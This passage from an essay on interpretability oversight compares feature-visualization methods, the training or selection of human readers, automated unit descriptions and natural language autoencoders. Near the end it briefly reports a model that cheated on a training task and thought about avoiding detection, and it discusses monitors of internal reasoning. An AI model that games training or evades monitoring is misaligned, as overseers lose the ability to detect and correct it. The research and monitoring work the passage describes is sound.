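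MACO images clearly improved accuracy compared with standard images or no images. Standard images did not help significantly. The published differences are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. By these differences, someone who would get 60% right without images would get about 66% with standard images, 75% with masked MACO images and 79% with unmasked ones. MACO's gain over standard images is then 9 to 13 percentage points, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in $d'$.

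That is a large improvement for readers who had only six practice trials. But all the units came from the output layer and stood for known categories such as broccoli and hot dogs. An overseer already knows what these units are for, and needs help mainly with units in the inner layers. The experimenters also excluded 17 people for scoring significantly below chance. Even if all 191 had been guessing, only about ten should have scored that badly, so some people probably misunderstood the question or consistently followed a wrong rule.

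Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up on maximizing the activation. Their method makes an image that produces the same spread of activations inside the network as real photographs do. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose 50 reference images: photographs of a category or, for an inner neuron, the patches of photographs that activate it most.
2. For each channel in several layers, sort the activations from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists over the reference images.
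3. Sort the new image's activations in the same way, and adjust its pixels to shrink the squared differences between the two lists.

Suppose a channel detects eyes, and its sorted activations at four positions are 0, 0, 0 and 6 in the references but 0, 6, 6 and 6 in the new image. The average squared difference is 18, and the computer reduces it by removing the extra eyes. Maximizing an activation doesn't penalize repetition, which is one reason standard images repeat the same parts. For inner neurons, VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributed to the neuron, so grass is less likely to appear in the picture for a neuron that detects beaks.

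In the main study, 58 people rated how well images matched a word or a set of reference images, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most useful result because people wrote them with no hint about the answer. A computer scored how close each description was in meaning to the true category, and VITAL's median was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

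A separate group of 42 people took a covering test on nine inner neurons. They scored 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the standard method. If each person judged three neurons per method, as seems likely from the percentages, VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers out of 126 and could be chance. Görgün and colleagues had no group without images, so their test can't show how much the images helped. The 83% in the MACO pilot suggests that photographs alone can give away most of the answers.

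Clearer images may also be less faithful to the network. When the MACO experimenters left out the random crops and noise, the images looked less natural but activated the unit more than twice as strongly. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images with the 50 natural exemplars for each of 90 inner neurons. A MACO image activated the neuron more strongly than an exemplar only about 26% of the time, a low rate for an image meant to show what activates the neuron most. The rate for VITAL images was about 56%.

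VITAL has a different weakness because its pictures imitate the reference images. If forks make a classifier output "cicada" but none of the 50 reference photographs of cicadas contains a fork, the picture will probably show an ordinary cicada without a fork. An overseer would read it easily but miss the fault.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a trade-off between staying close to natural images and activating the unit. Instead of looking for one best image, they draw images from an adjusted distribution:

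$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common image $x$ is among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation it causes, and $\beta$ sets how strongly activation affects the sampling. Suppose 10% of images contain fur and activate a feature at 2, and the rest leave it at 0. With $\beta = 0$, 10% of the sampled images contain fur, and with $\beta = 1$, about 45% do. A reader could look at samples for several values of $\beta$ and see more than the images that activate the feature most. But a second network has to generate the images, so readers again can't be sure which network a detail came from.

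### Selected readers

An employer could also select people who are already good at this kind of task. Growns and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who compare fingerprints well also tend to compare faces and other kinds of image well, which suggests a general ability. The fingerprint trainees' scores over their first year suggest that this ability is fairly stable.

How much selection gains depends on how well the selection test predicts later performance. If the correlation between the two is $r$, and scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain in standard deviations is

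$$\text{gain} = r\,i,$$

where $i$ is how far the selected group's average lies above everyone's average on the selection test. It is about 1.75 for the best tenth of candidates, 1.27 for the best quarter and 0.80 for the best half.

The lesson on rare fingerprint details improved novices' scores by about a third of a standard deviation. An employer who could turn away nine applicants out of ten could match that gain with a weak selection test, one that correlated only 0.19 with performance. Matching the illustrated slides, which improved scores by a full standard deviation, would take a correlation of about 0.57.

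An obvious way to select readers of feature visualizations is to test them on 100 two-choice trials. If people's true ability varies by 6 percentage points, as the sample-size calculation for the proposed experiment assumed, choosing the best tenth would raise average accuracy from 72% to about 80%. If it varies by only 3 points, the gain would be about 3 points, because most of the differences between scores would be luck. Nobody appears to have measured this spread, or tested whether skill with fingerprints or faces predicts skill with feature visualizations. The rejected responses from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's repeat workers could also help, by showing whether the same people did well both times.

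| Change | Gain in $d'$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MACO instead of standard images | about 0.4 to 0.6 | under 30 seconds of computing per image |
| VITAL instead of MACO images | about 0.6, from few answers | 2 to 3 minutes of computing per inner neuron |
| Choosing the best tenth of candidates | about 0.4, if ability varies by 6 points | 2.2 hours of testing per reader chosen |
| Lesson on rare fingerprint details | 0.2 | 5.5 minutes per reader |
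| Illustrated slides on fingerprints | 0.75 | one short session per reader |
| Six-day course on feature visualizations | unknown | 3.3 hours of practice per reader |

The gains come from different tasks, so the order of the rows matters more than the exact numbers, and even the order is uncertain. Better images have the advantage that any number of readers can use them once they are made. Generating VITAL images for 7,000 inner neurons would take one machine 10 to 15 days. Natural exemplars take even less computation and have helped untrained people more than any of these changes is likely to.

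Selecting readers suits a company that hires specialist inspectors, but is less useful to a hospital that has to give the oversight job to someone already on its staff. An employer could combine selection with the other options, although people who start out well may gain less from training.

### Automated readers

People can't read every unit, however skilled they are. Looking at each of 70 million units once, for 8 seconds, would take one person about 78 years of full-time work.

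Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published their data with this problem in mind, hoping other researchers would build a measure of how readable a unit is to people, and even train networks to score well on it. Simple measures did not work. For example, units that respond to only a few images were no easier to read than others.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced a measure that automates the two-photograph test. A network trained to judge similarity the way people do compares each photograph with the reference images, and a unit scores well if the strongly activating photograph is clearly the closer match. Automating the test allowed researchers to score 70 million units. But the measure only estimates how readable a unit is and doesn't identify what the unit responds to. It also imitates the judgments of untrained people, so it could give a low score to a unit that people might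 learn to read.

Other systems use a language model to describe a unit in words from inputs that activate it. To test the description, a second model uses it to predict the unit's activations on new inputs. EleutherAI, a research group, has proposed a stricter test for sparse autoencoder features, which would put the predicted activations back into the original model and check whether the model still behaves the same way. Even perfect descriptions would leave some difference, because the sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's activity imperfectly.

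Easier tests can give misleading results. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that patterns in how evaluation data are put together can inflate the scores of automated descriptions. The same kind of problem arises when people solve two-photograph trials by category.

A newer approach translates a language model's whole internal state into text instead of explaining individual units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model they wanted to explain. The first receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The second reconstructs the activations from the description alone, and training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. The reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a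 scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect.

The descriptions have helped investigators. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Anthropic also reports that when another model cheated on a training task, the descriptions showed it thinking about how to avoid detection.

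But the descriptions also make false claims, usually getting the theme right and the details wrong, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. The training requires only that the second copy can use a description to reconstruct the activation, not that the description is true. In one test on a smaller model, a pair of networks started from deliberately false descriptions. About 99% of that pair's claims were implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normally trained pair (0.68 against 0.70). A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is true.

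Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. The team has also shifted its focus from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely, piece by piece, to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

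Even a leading laboratory now puts less weight on explaining every part, which weakens the case for training large numbers of people to read units. This change doesn't make feature visualizations obsolete, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their method for language models, not image classifiers.

### Who checks the automated readers

The main argument for still training people is that an automated reader can give a fluent but wrong description, and an overseer who can't read the evidence has to trust it. Agreement between two automated readers provides little reassurance if they learned from similar data. But a computer can check many of the claims without a trained human reader. If an automated reader describes a unit as responding to fur, a researcher can show the network thousands of photographs with and without fur and compare the activations. People matter most where there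 is no known right answer to check against, for example in deciding whether a classifier of skin lesions should respond to a ruler at the edge of the photograph. That decision requires knowledge of skin lesions more than practice with synthetic images.

Human checkers also have to be accurate to be of much use. Suppose one automated reader misreads 5% of units, another misreads 10%, and an employer wants to find out which is better. A perfect checker would need to examine about 430 units from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A checker who is right 80% of the time would need about 3,200 from each, because she would disagree with the first reader on 23% of units and the second on 26%, mostly through her own mistakes. A checker who is right 95% of the time would need about 800.

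A course that raised a few checkers' accuracy from 80% to 95% would cut their work by three quarters. No experiment has shown that people can reach 95% with feature visualizations alone, and it would make sense to give the checkers photographs and experimental results as well. The course should include plausible but false machine-written descriptions, because the checkers would have to catch them.
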